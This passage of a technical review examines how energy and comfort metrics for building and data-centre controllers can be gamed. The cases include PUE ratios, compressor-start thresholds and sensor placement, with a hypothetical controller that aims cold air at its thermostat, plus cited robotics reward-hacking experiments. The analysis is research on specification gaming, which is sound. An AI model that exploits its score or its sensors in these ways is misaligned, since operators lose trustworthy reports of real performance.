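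The reward for the reinforcement-learning controllers in the same study also stops changing at roughly 4 °C outside the band during occupied hours, and the hotel valve controller's penalty stops growing beyond 2 °C. Caps like these keep a few extreme readings from dominating training. The Smart Buildings Challenge instead uses a penalty that grows in proportion to the violation up to 5 °C and with its square beyond that.

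A penalty can also stay at zero until discomfort reaches a threshold. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) count discomfort only when people are present and PPD exceeds 20%, a threshold they take from ASHRAE's guidelines. PPD reaches 20% at a PMV of about 0.85, which corresponds to between 27 and 28 °C in the office zone in summer. Extra warmth below that point adds no penalty, but at the threshold the penalty jumps from zero to the equivalent of 20 kilowatts of power, so the best policy on a hot day is likely to keep the zone just below it.

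### The price of a kelvin-hour

In the usual reward, −energy − w × discomfort, the weight w converts discomfort into an equivalent amount of energy. For the 192-square-metre Brussels house that Liebeskind and colleagues simulated, their formula treats one kelvin-hour of discomfort as equivalent to 4w kilowatt-hours of electricity. At the lowest weight they tried, 0.02, accepting a kelvin-hour of discomfort raises the reward if it saves more than 0.08 kWh. At the highest, 2, it has to save more than 8 kWh.

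They tested twelve weights between these values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with MPC and two learning algorithms, SAC and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C. Its half-width varied between episodes, from 0.5 to 3 °C when the family was at home and from 3 to 10 °C otherwise.

These are soft limits, which a controller may break at a price. Liebeskind and colleagues also built versions with hard limits, which ask for the least energy that involves no violation at all. The results are averages over three fortnights of test weather:

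| Controller | Comfort limit | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI loop | None (follows a setpoint) | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Soft, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Soft, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | Soft, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | Hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At a weight of w = 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Replacing the soft limit with a hard one raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 30% for DDPG and 33% for SAC. Below about w = 0.16, the algorithms could differ widely at the same weight, but each could reach nearly the same combinations of energy and comfort if its weight was chosen separately. In this study of one house in one climate, with exact weather forecasts, the designer's choice of score affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did.

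The same figures help distinguish a badly chosen discomfort weight from bad planning. At w = 0.02, leaving the heat pump idle gives a total penalty of 48, against 104 for keeping the house warm, so the weight favours leaving the heating off. At w = 0.07, the penalty for idling rises to 168 while the penalty for keeping the house warm stays at 104, yet MPC still left the heating off. That was a mistake by its own score, and it happened because MPC gave no value to warmth left in the house beyond its 24-hour horizon. The learned controllers began heating at lower weights than MPC did. Therefore, only the idleness at the lowest weights counts as metric exploitation.

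The last few kelvin-hours take by far the most energy to remove. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour took between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from w = 2 to a hard limit took about 13 kWh per kelvin-hour for MPC, 25 for SAC and 75 for DDPG.

### Why a hard limit acts like a large weight

A limit's shadow price is the energy or money it takes to remove the last bit of violation. If the penalty is proportional to the violation and its weight w is above the shadow price, the penalty for breaking the limit is always larger than the saving. The optimiser then keeps to the limit whenever it can, and the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one. A squared penalty doesn't have this property, because the penalty for the first hundredth of a degree is almost zero and nearly always smaller than the saving.

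Sometimes no setting satisfies the limit. The Brussels house has no cooling, and a test can begin with the temperature already outside the band. A hard limit then needs a fallback, usually to minimize the violation, and a very large weight has the same effect. Liebeskind and colleagues implemented the hard limit in MPC as a weight of 1,000. Their hard-limited learners used a Lagrangian method, in which the training program raises the weight while violations exceed a target. Because the target was zero and some violation was unavoidable, the weight reached its permitted maximum of 100 in every run. The 30 to 33% rise in energy use therefore depends on that maximum, which is fifty times the largest soft weight in the table.

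Chen and colleagues measured the shadow price directly, using model predictive control in the Smart Buildings Challenge, whose score weights comfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each. On the 30 training scenarios, they estimated that the gain in comfort outweighed the added energy cost and emissions at any comfort weight above about 0.15, so the contest's weight was nearly four times what it needed to be. When they lowered the controller's internal comfort weight too far, energy cost and emissions fell by 3% while comfort loss rose more than sixfold.

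They then rescored the same runs with the comfort weight lowered to 0.006, and a controller that did little to maintain comfort beat the hard-limited one by 28%. The sbsim weights in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* are 0.2 for comfort and 0.4 each for energy and carbon. These correspond to a comfort weight of 0.1 on the contest's scale, which is below the crossover. But the two scores may measure comfort loss differently, and the agent trained with those weights finished with no violations in the hours when violations were counted.

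A weight that suits one building can be too low for another. The soft weight that did best on the training scenarios was 3.9% worse than the hard limit across 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A hard limit avoids this problem because it has no weight to choose.

Even a well-chosen penalty doesn't guarantee comfort. Chen and colleagues also trained PPO on the contest's own score, and it never learned to keep rooms within the comfort band, although the penalty for violations far outweighed the savings. They suspect that sharing one reward across all zones diluted the signal from each cold or overheated room. Because the violations lowered the controller's score, this was a training failure, not exploitation.

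Neither kind of limit fixes a flawed method of counting discomfort. A hard limit on the average temperature of ten rooms still allows one of them to be at 16 °C, and a hard limit that applies only on weekdays doesn't protect people who work on Saturday. A hard limit makes a flat penalty harmless only while the plant can keep temperatures within the comfort band. If a heatwave overwhelms the cooling, the controller falls back on the penalty, which stops increasing at its cap however hot the rooms get.

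### Exploitation or the requested trade

An older comparison shows how hard it can be to classify a violation that pays. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, used Sinergym, a framework that connects learning algorithms to a building simulator. One test building was a data centre with a recommended temperature range of 18 to 27 °C. The reward gave energy and temperature equal weights of 0.5. A learning algorithm called TD3 earned more reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates:

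| Climate | Power saved by TD3 | Time outside the range, TD3 | Reward, rule-based | Reward, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 5.5% | 29.9% | −0.331 | −0.326 |
| Mixed | 4.0% | 17.3% | −0.877 | −0.856 |
| Hot | 6.3% | 14.9% | −1.282 | −1.216 |

The rule-based controller was outside the range 0.003% of the time. Manjavacas and colleagues wrote that the extra violation was "ultimately profitable for the agent". They also pointed out that the violations were small, and that in the hot climate temperatures exceeded the upper limit by less than 0.7 °C.

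The published averages show that TD3 gained more by saving energy than it lost through comfort violations. The rule-based controller hardly ever left the range, so its penalty is almost entirely for energy, which is enough to separate the energy and comfort parts of TD3's penalty. In the hot climate, TD3 gained about 0.081 per step by saving energy and lost about 0.015 through violations. In the cool climate, it gained about 0.018 and lost about 0.013.

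In the same study's five-zone office, no learned controller earned a higher reward than the rule-based one, so the question of exploitation doesn't arise there. The rule-based controller was also a weak reference, because its summer setpoints were 26 and 29 °C and the study counted anything above 26 °C as a violation.

TD3's behaviour is arguably a legitimate trade, because the designers set a penalty for violations and the policy incurred it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe the ratio of the two weights as selecting an operating point between energy and comfort, and Liebeskind and colleagues treat their twelve weights the same way. On this view, an owner who dislikes the result should change the weight. If every unwelcome operating point counted as exploitation, the term would cover any disagreement about how warm a building should be.

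That argument assumes that somebody knowingly chose how much discomfort counts against energy use. Manjavacas and colleagues regarded equal weights as the fairest choice, but the balance also depends on two constants that convert watts and degrees to a common scale, and they set those by experiment. This practice is common. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights set by trial. A data-centre operator who was told that the weights were equal could not have known that the data centre would spend 15 to 30% of the year outside the recommended range.

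Whether TD3 exploited its metric therefore depends on what the 27 °C limit was for. If the operator needed it to protect equipment, TD3 scored higher while doing worse at the job, and the exploitation is visible in the numbers. If the limit was only guidance, many operators would accept a few tenths of a degree in exchange for 4 to 6% less power. The study supports both readings, because it cites the range as a recommendation but also says the range is meant to keep the equipment safe.

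Shi and Jones remove much of this ambiguity by asking the user to set a budget of kelvin-hours per step in advance. MPC compares this budget with the violations that have occurred, relaxing the comfort band while it is under budget and tightening it when it is over. The user has therefore agreed to violations within the budget, and only those beyond it count as a failure. In the simulated Brussels house, a budget equal to an average violation of 0.02 °C cut energy use by 32% and kelvin-hours by 36% compared with the default controller. Adjusting a penalty weight could produce similar totals, but nobody could tell beforehand which weight to use.

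A budget still depends on which hours count. The family in the Brussels house is out for 65 hours a week, when the band is so wide that violations are zero. At the loosest budget tested, an average of 0.2 °C over the whole week, the controller can accumulate 13 kelvin-hours of unused budget while the house is empty. If it uses them all when the family is home, the average violation during those hours is 0.33 °C. Shi and Jones limit the depth of any one violation by capping how far the controller can relax the band. The cap was 1 °C in the simulations. In three six-day trials in an occupied Swiss house, they lowered it to 0.5 °C and treated the controlled floor as occupied around the clock, so no empty hours could add to the budget. Average violations stayed close to or below the limits they had set.

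## Plant metrics: energy ratios, start counts and omitted emissions

The energy half of the usual reward can also mislead a controller, particularly when the designer scores energy as a ratio. The best-known case is the data centre, where operators judge cooling by power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment, so a value of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and power conversion used no energy. *Is Hot IT a False Economy?* (Clement, Burdett and colleagues, 2022) gives a worldwide average PUE of 2.5 for 2007 and 1.59 for 2020.

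### A better ratio with a higher total

Suppose a controller raises the temperature of the air it supplies to the servers. The chillers have less to do, but servers contain fans of their own, which speed up when the incoming air is warm. An illustrative site might change like this:

| | Cooler air | Warmer air |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 1,000 kW | 1,080 kW |
| Cooling | 300 kW | 250 kW |
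| Other | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| Total | 1,400 kW | 1,430 kW |
| PUE | 1.40 | 1.32 |

The site draws 30 kW more, yet its PUE has improved. Server fans count as computing equipment, so the extra 80 kW they draw increases the denominator as if it were useful work. PUE would have fallen to 1.37 even if the warmer air had saved no cooling power.

In this example the servers' power rises by 8%. Any rise above 5% outweighs the 50 kW saved on cooling, so the total goes up. Clement and colleagues measured this kind of rise by running a standard benchmark on six server configurations in a wind tunnel, with inlet air between 20 and 30 °C. Computing performance didn't change, but power was 2 to 6% higher in the warmest range. Some fans turned 25 to 50% faster, and a fan turning 50% faster draws more than three times the power.

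Power rises more in hotter air. *Data Center Efficiency and Reliability at Wider Operating Ranges* (2013), a white paper from the industry group The Green Grid, puts the increase in server power at up to 20% between 20 °C and the top of the allowable temperature range. The increase is typically half as large in newer servers built for hotter rooms as in older ones. Servers in the same aisle can also respond differently. In *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Monitoring Methods in a Data Center Environment*, Tradat, Khalili and colleagues (2017) warmed the air supplied to a test aisle of 242 servers from 18 to 26 °C. The fans sped up by about 8% in one Dell model and about 4% in another, but did not speed up in an HP model.

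The type of cooling plant also affects whether total energy rises. Clement and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a data centre in London and raised its temperature setpoint from about 22 to 28 °C. The extra server power often cancelled the cooling savings when units cooled the air directly with refrigerant, but total energy always fell with water chillers. Running warmer can therefore save energy at one site and waste it at another, even though PUE improves at both.

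Liquid cooling doesn't remove the problem, because hot chips leak more current. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, combined measurements of this leakage with simulations of cooling plants that evaporate water. Total energy was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, but the cooling system's contribution to PUE kept falling above those temperatures. Training a controller on PUE would therefore reward it for running the San Francisco site too warm.

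The industry has known for years that lowering PUE can raise a data centre's total power. The Green Grid's white paper called this a "perverse effect" and advised against using it to manipulate PUE. *Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies* confirmed the effect in another wind tunnel, and ENERGY STAR's official US guidance, *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, warns that PUE may miss the extra fan energy. Warm data centres can still make sense. The white paper argues that where outside air can do the cooling, some extra server power on hot days almost certainly costs less than installing and running chillers.

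### Ratios that look inside the server

Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2013), in *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, proposed two further ratios to deal with the fans:

ITUE = energy into the computing equipment / energy into its processors, memory and other computing parts

TUE = PUE × ITUE = total site energy / energy into those computing parts

In one comparison, two sites each have 10,000 servers, identical cooling and the same output. One site's cheap servers draw 330 watts each, while the other's draw 266 watts because they have better fans and power supplies. In both, 198 watts reach the computing parts. The efficient servers cut the site's total from 5.3 to 4.66 megawatts, yet PUE worsens from 1.60 to 1.74 because the servers use less energy while the cooling uses the same amount. TUE improves from 2.67 to 2.33, in line with the total.

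*Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) describes the same fault when software saves computing energy. This matters for any controller that can switch servers off. If the illustrative site shut down 100 kW of idle servers and its cooling power fell by 30 kW, total power would drop to 1,270 kW but PUE would rise from 1.40 to 1.41. A controller trained to minimize PUE would therefore leave the idle servers running.

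TUE corrects for extra fan power but not for extra leakage current in the processors. Suppose the illustrative site's IT equipment draws 1,000 kW, of which 850 kW reaches the computing components. If the extra 80 kW goes to fans, TUE rises from 1.65 to 1.68, which correctly reflects the site's lower efficiency. If the 80 kW is lost to leakage in the processors, it counts as power used for computing, and TUE falls to 1.54 even though the site has become less efficient.

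TUE is also hard to measure. Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had no power meters beyond the supply unit in each cabinet, so Patterson and colleagues estimated the remaining losses from public information about other manufacturers' machines and arrived at a TUE of 1.86.

For training a cooling controller, total energy is simpler than any of these ratios. Patterson and colleagues point out that it is enough to compare sites that do the same work. A controller that only sets temperatures usually leaves the work unchanged. If the controller also schedules computing jobs, total energy rewards it for postponing them, so the score needs a penalty for unfinished work. *SustainDC* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated data centres, includes such a penalty.

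### Controllers trained on PUE

At least one learned controller did have PUE as its target. Li, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for two simulated server rooms to minimise

PUE + λ ln(1 + exp(T₁ − φ)) + λ ln(1 + exp(T₂ − φ))

T₁ and T₂ are the average temperatures of the air leaving the servers in each room, φ is the overheating threshold and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because T₁ and T₂ are averages, they can hide hot spots. The policy cut cooling costs by about 11% compared with a manually configured controller.

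That saving doesn't appear to come from exploiting PUE. In the simulation, a recorded workload sets the servers' power, and the description doesn't mention that power rising in warm air. Because the denominator of PUE is fixed, lowering PUE is the same as lowering total energy. The two would differ if a developer trained a controller on the same score with real servers or added server fans to the simulator. PUE's definition therefore allows a learned controller to exploit it, but a test in Li and colleagues' simulator couldn't reveal this.

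Engineers can also use a model's PUE predictions to guide a plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes neural networks that predicted PUE accurately enough to help engineers configure a site. Even an accurate prediction of PUE doesn't show whether total energy use will fall, and the review notes that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to actual energy savings.

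Several more recent designs avoid the ratio. The default reward for Naug and colleagues' cooling controller is minus the sum of cooling and computing energy. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025) penalises its cooling controller for the data centre's total power, and an automatically generated reward in *DCoPilot* (2026) also includes computing power.

A score in kilowatts can still leave out some of the power a plant uses. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, the reward for the cooling towers counts only the towers' own power. A policy could slow the tower fans and send warmer water to the servers, and this reward would not count any extra power the servers drew. A separate reward for keeping the servers cool may limit this, and the published formulas don't show that any policy has done it.

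### Counting compressor starts

Each start wears a heat pump's compressor, but most reward functions penalize only energy use and discomfort. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) added a charge of €0.0133 per start, which spreads the price of a €2,000 compressor over 150,000 starts. The compressor counted as running whenever its command was above 0.1% of full capacity, and a start was any step from off to running. Starts less than an hour apart incurred a surcharge.

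A controller can avoid the penalty for compressor starts by never running the compressor or by never stopping it. Leaving it off would make the house very cold, so the discomfort penalty favours continuous running. Heat pumps with an inverter, which varies the compressor's speed, are designed to run for long periods at part load, whereas a simpler unit would switch on and off.

Ahmed and colleagues trained SAC and PPO with the same reward on a surrogate of a house. They then tested both policies in BOPTEST's simulated Brussels house over two fourteen-day periods, one at the peak of the heating season and one in typical heating weather. The built-in controller served as the reference:

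| Period | Controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Published cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Built-in | 1.07 | 8.38 | 0.909 |
| Peak | SAC | 0 | 0.78 | 1.013 |
| Peak | PPO | 4.29 | 6.9 | 0.631 |
| Typical | Built-in | 1.50 | 9.45 | 0.413 |
| Typical | SAC | 0 | 6.32 | 0.631 |
| Typical | PPO | 2.64 | 9.09 | 0.255 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that SAC learned to run the heat pump like an inverter unit, whereas PPO settled into switching between off and full power. They attribute SAC's behaviour to its training, which favours varied commands and keeps the policy away from the extremes. PPO's extra starts raised its own wear charge, so it wasn't exploiting the start count.

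SAC's start count of zero depends heavily on the 0.1% threshold. Its command fell as low as 0.7% of capacity in the peak period and 0.1% in the typical one. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is permissive, since a real inverter needs at least 10 to 20% of capacity to run stably. SAC's average command in the typical period was 9.8%, which is below that range. A real unit held at its minimum would have delivered more heat than the policy asked for, and would probably have had to switch off at times.

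Ahmed and colleagues used a different rule for the reference, the built-in controller, which they counted as running when the heat pump drew more than 50 watts. If power is proportional to the command, a heat pump at 0.1% would draw that much only if it drew more than 50 kW at full capacity, far more than a house needs. Some of SAC's lowest commands would therefore probably have counted as off under this rule.

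A stricter threshold could be tested in two steps. Recounting the existing runs with every command below 10 or 20% treated as off, for all three controllers, would show how much of the result comes from the definition of "off". Retraining with a simulated heat pump that stops below its minimum would show whether SAC still runs it continuously. In mild weather, SAC might have to overheat the house to avoid a start, which the energy and discomfort terms would penalize.

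The count also measures only part of "smooth" control. From one step to the next, SAC changed its command more on average than the built-in controller did in both periods, by 0.046 against 0.021 in the peak period and 0.025 against 0.018 in the typical one.

SAC clearly improved comfort, at least in the simulator, but the added cost varied. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the peak period, when discomfort fell by 90.7% and cost rose by 11.5%. In the typical period, discomfort fell by 33% and cost rose by 53%. They argue that the avoided wear is worth more than the added cost, because SAC saved 15 starts worth €0.20 in the peak period for an extra €0.10.

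This comparison probably mixes units. The built-in controller's published energy use in the peak period is 3.5 kWh, which would average only about 10 watts for a whole house. Liebeskind and colleagues' PI loop used 2.50 kWh per square metre over the same length of time in the Brussels house, so the published energy and cost figures are most likely per square metre too. For 192 square metres, SAC's extra cost would then be about €20 in the peak period and €42 in the typical one, against €0.20 and €0.28 of avoided wear. Continuous running could still be worth the extra cost for the comfort, but the savings on compressor wear would not cover it.

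SAC's policy used near-zero commands, which the threshold rewards but real equipment can't follow. This brings the case closer to demonstrated exploitation than the PUE example. The way starts are counted makes exploitation possible, but nobody has shown that the policy would start a real compressor more often than the built-in controller does.

### Emissions, wear and water outside the score

Ahmed and colleagues' reward has no term for carbon dioxide, and in the typical period SAC's emissions rose from 0.296 to 0.454 kg (53%). Emissions were about 0.167 kg per kWh for every controller in both periods, so an emissions term would have acted just like a heavier penalty on energy use. Omitting a quantity lets a controller exploit the score in a separate way only if it can change that quantity without a matching change in something the score counts.

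A reward based on energy use can miss changes in emissions where the carbon emitted per kWh varies by the hour. Naug and colleagues aimed to reduce a data centre's carbon footprint, and their simulations include hourly carbon data, but the cooling controller's default reward weights every kWh equally. Moving cooling into a high-carbon hour therefore wouldn't lower the controller's score if energy use stayed the same. Designers can reduce this problem by giving the cooling controller a share of the carbon-based rewards that train the job scheduler and the battery controller.

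PUE leaves out wear on the servers. According to manufacturers' data in The Green Grid's white paper, servers running continuously at 35 °C fail nearly 1.6 times as often as those at 20 °C. But Clement and colleagues cite an Intel report that found no increase in component failures over eight years at about 33 °C. A controller trained on PUE won't necessarily damage servers, but PUE wouldn't register the damage if it did.

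Water use is easier for a controller to influence. Many cooling plants get rid of heat by evaporating water, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that they use between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kWh of computing, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature. At the median of 1.2 litres, a 1,000 kW computing load evaporates about 29,000 litres a day. Much of this depends on the outdoor temperature at which the plant is set to start spraying. Raising that setting from 1 to 20 °C cut median water use by 70%.

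Spraying doesn't always improve PUE, because the spray pumps use power too. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in 76% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature that Zhang and colleagues examined. Evaporative cooling saved energy over a wider range of coolant temperatures in dry regions than elsewhere, and it used the most water where the climate was both dry and hot. A controller trained only to reduce energy use therefore benefits most from using extra water in places where water may be scarce.

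Zhang and colleagues recommend that standards cover water usage effectiveness, the litres evaporated per kWh of computing, alongside PUE. Like PUE, this ratio divides by computing energy, so power wasted inside the servers can make it look better than it should. A daily limit in litres wouldn't have this flaw.

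## Sensor placement and readings that miss the room

A comfort score depends on where an installer put the thermometer. Offices usually have one on a wall, and some houses have one in the duct that carries air back to the heating unit. In a data centre, a few sensors in the cold aisle, the corridor servers draw air from, may represent hundreds of server inlets. The air around people, or at a particular server's inlet, can be several degrees warmer or cooler than the reading. This error affects both hand-written and learned controllers. It becomes sensor gaming only when a controller earns reward by increasing it.

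### How far off a reading can be

Manufacturers typically recommend mounting a thermostat on an interior wall, 1.5 m above the floor, away from sunlight, draughts and heaters. Comfort standards use the operative temperature where people are, which is 0.6 m above the floor for someone sitting. At low air speeds, operative temperature is the average of the air temperature and the mean radiant temperature.

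In *Which sensor type at which location should offices with south orientated window*, Borier, Kazanci and colleagues (2019) tested six commercial thermostats by the window, at the desk and on the wall of a climate chamber fitted out as a two-person office. A heated window and floor simulated the sun's heat, and a cooled ceiling kept the room at 26 °C. Readings were highest near the window at 1.1 m and lowest on the wall at 1.5 m. The casing also affected the readings, and the thermostat with the largest enclosure was the most sensitive to radiant heat and read highest at every location.

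Borier and colleagues then used a known relation between setpoints and energy use to calculate the effect on cooling. Compared with an accurate reference sensor, the highest reading would raise energy use by 14.6%, while the lowest would cut it by 9.4% and leave the room too warm. These figures are for one small room, but the range is wide compared with the average saving of 13% in whole-building field trials of advanced controllers. If a new controller reads a different sensor from the old one, part of its reported saving may come from the change of sensor.

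Other sources agree on the direction but give fewer figures. In *Comfort control and improved thermostat location in conference rooms*, Ghanta, Kongoletos and Glicksman (2021) combined measurements with an airflow simulation of a room with a large external window. The wall thermostat's deviation was large and changed with the season, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove it. *A Novel Method for Thermostat Set Point Prediction* notes that many thermostats hang near a front door or in a hallway, where they are exposed to warm and cold draughts. Warm air also collects near the ceiling, so a thermostat's height affects its reading. *A Peace Plan to End Thermostat Wars*, in the trade magazine Contracting Business, gives a rule of thumb that an outside wall is often 3 to 8 °F (about 2 to 4 °C) warmer or cooler than the core of the building.

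Position also affects how quickly a sensor responds. In a comparison published by REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, sensors outside the occupied zone responded much more slowly to changes in the room, which reduced the energy savings. A controller that relies on a slow sensor keeps heating or cooling after the people in the room are comfortable.

A controller can also plan with one sensor while another controls the equipment. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran an RL controller and an MPC controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). Both measured the temperature in the return duct, which carries mixed air from the whole house, and sent setpoints to a thermostat with its own sensor elsewhere. If the air at the thermostat is warmer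 than the air in the duct, heating stops before the duct reaches the planned temperature. Mulayim and colleagues report that this mismatch added noise to the data the RL controller kept learning from.

The RL controller kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, against a preferred average of 19.5 °C, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The sensor mismatch can't fully explain the shortfall, because MPC used the same sensors and averaged 19.1 °C. Two of the three reports came when the recorded temperature was 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had scheduled for that hour. Either the schedule didn't match what they wanted or the duct reading didn't reflect the temperature they felt. This was not sensor gaming, because a setpoint for the whole house gave the controller no obvious way to warm the duct while leaving the rooms cold.

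### A cold jet on the thermostat

In the office zone, suppose that some of the 16 °C supply air blows past the thermostat, and let k be the jet's share of the air around it:

reading = (1 − k) × room temperature + k × 16

A controller that holds the reading at 24 °C then leaves the room at

room temperature = (24 − 16k) / (1 − k)

If the room's layout fixes k at 0.1, the room sits at 24.9 °C. A PI loop, an MPC controller and a learned policy would all make this error. An engineer who knows about the error can correct it by lowering the setpoint to 23.2 °C.

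If the controller has motorised vanes, it can aim the jet at the thermostat. With the room at 24.9 °C, this raises k to 0.3, and the reading drops at once from 24 to 22.2 °C, although the room is no cooler. The controller can then cut back the cooling until the reading returns to 24 °C, at which point the room is at 27.4 °C. If it is 32 °C outside, the warmer room takes in 36% less heat through its walls and windows. The reward reflects the saving but no discomfort, even though PPD rises from about 5% to about 20%.

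Only this second case is sensor gaming, because aiming the jet changes the reading by more than it changes the room. The same thing can happen in winter, when the supply air differs even more from the room air:

| Season | Supply air | Reading held at | Room at k = 0.1 | Room at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 16 °C | 24 °C | 24.9 °C | 27.4 °C |
| Winter | 35 °C | 21 °C | 19.4 °C | 15.0 °C |

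The room would probably settle below the model's figure of 27.4 °C. A jet reaches less far as its flow falls, so k would shrink as the controller cut back the cooling.

To learn this behaviour, a controller needs an action that directly affects the sensor. Boitel and Zhang's policy has no such action because it can only nudge a thermostat setpoint within a safe range, while a conventional loop runs the plant. A policy that sets fans, dampers or vanes has more opportunity to learn it.

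A controller can gain reward by disturbing a sensor only if the reward is computed from that sensor's readings. In a simulator, the developer can compute the reward from the room's true temperature instead, so aiming an air jet at the thermostat earns nothing.

Finally, the controller has to try the action during training, and the reading has to change as a result. A simulator with a single temperature per room in effect sets k to zero, so a policy trained there can't discover that blowing on the thermostat changes the reading. A controller trained in a real building or an airflow simulator could. A frozen policy might still blow on a thermostat by accident, for example if someone moves the sensor into the jet after training, but training wouldn't have selected the policy for doing so.

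### The closest demonstrations

No published field case appears to show a learned building controller gaming a temperature sensor in this way. The vehicle and data-centre studies below don't report one either, and the question remains open for greenhouses. The jet is therefore a possibility inferred from the setup.

Robotics research has closer examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, lists a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task among typical reward hacks. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested the idea with simulated robots whose sensors fail under certain conditions. In one task, a robot moving faster than a set speed received a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever that force exceeded a threshold. The bonus imitated how motion sensors on legged robots can malfunction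 under hard impacts. A policy trained with the bonus did worse at the real task than one trained without it.

The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can learn to exploit a sensor fault instead of doing its task. It doesn't show how often such faults occur, because the researchers wrote the fault into the simulator and set a high reward for exploiting it. In another of their tasks, random actions were very unlikely to uncover the hack, but the learner found it consistently once the target in some episode lay inside the region where the hack worked. A building controller might likewise never try the combination of vane angle and fan speed that exploits its sensor unless ordinary operation brought it close to those settings.

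### Air speed in a car cabin

Cars make the jet problem more acute because the vents are close to the passengers and the fan can change conditions within seconds. Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, trained a policy in a simulated cabin to keep the equivalent temperature, which allows for radiant heat and air movement, between 23 and 25 °C. At air speeds above 0.1 m/s they computed it as

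E = 0.55 A + 0.45 R + (0.24 − 0.75 √v)(36.5 − A) / (1 + I)

A is the air temperature, R is the radiant temperature, v is the air speed at the passenger in metres per second, and I is the clothing insulation, fixed at 0.7 clo. The simulator doesn't calculate v, so Brusey and colleagues set it to one tenth of the flow at the vent, a ratio they chose from published measurements.

The policy sets the vent flow, so its action enters the comfort term directly. If the air and surfaces are all at 26 °C and the air is nearly still, the equivalent temperature is also 26 °C, which counts as uncomfortable. At an assumed air speed of 0.5 m/s, it falls to 24.2 °C, inside the comfort band. If only half that speed reached the passenger, the true equivalent temperature would be 25.2 °C, outside the band, but the policy would still receive the full comfort reward. The reward does little to discourage fan use,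 because the penalty for one step at full fan speed is less than 1% of the penalty for one uncomfortable step.

Here, too, the setup would let the policy gain from an error in the assumed ratio, but the published results don't show whether it did. Brusey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure equivalent temperature directly in a real cabin and propose estimating it from several cheap sensors.

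Their results also show how much the choice of sensor matters even without gaming. A hand-written controller that ran the fan at full speed until the cabin neared its target kept the passenger comfortable 13% of the time when it read the air temperature, and 55% when it read the average of the air and interior temperatures. The learned policy reached 67%, a smaller gain than the hand-written controller got from the change of sensor.

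### Hot spots in data centres

The average temperature in a server hall can be acceptable even when a few machines are drawing in hot air. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* describes a layout with sensors at server inlets, along the cold and hot aisles and in the return air. With that many sensors, how the controller combines the readings matters as much as where the sensors are.

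Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a large Google data centre where the older controllers regulated the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit. That temperature responds quickly, but it is only a proxy for the cold-aisle temperature, which depends on several units. The new controller could regulate the cold-aisle temperature directly. Its running cost was 90.7% of the older controllers' when it regulated the cold aisle and 94% when it regulated the outlet air. The difference is approximate because the comparison used different days and only data close to the setpoints. It still suggests that measuring closer to the servers can save money as well as protect them.

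Lazic and colleagues' controller used the median of each local group of sensors, partly to tolerate failed ones. In a group of five, one faulty sensor hardly affects the median, but using the median can also hide a hot spot. If four sensors read 24 °C and the fifth reads 35 °C, the median is 24 °C whether the fifth sensor is broken or a server is overheating.

This controller meets every condition of the jet model. It sets the fans and valves of dozens of cooling units, its cost function uses readings from sensors in the air those units supply, and it learned its model from three hours of random changes to the controls. In principle, it could cool the sensors better than the servers between them. The reported temperatures show no sign of this, but they come from the same sensors, so they couldn't reveal it. Having several sensors along the racks also leaves little unmonitored space to exploit.

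Meta has used a learned policy to set the supply airflow at one of its data-centre regions since 2021. The policy reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification, and it tracked the maximum in the cold aisle as well as the average. A maximum reveals a hot spot that an average or median would hide, if there is a sensor there. Detecting hot spots is particularly important when controlling airflow, because too little airflow can let hot exhaust air return to the server inlets.

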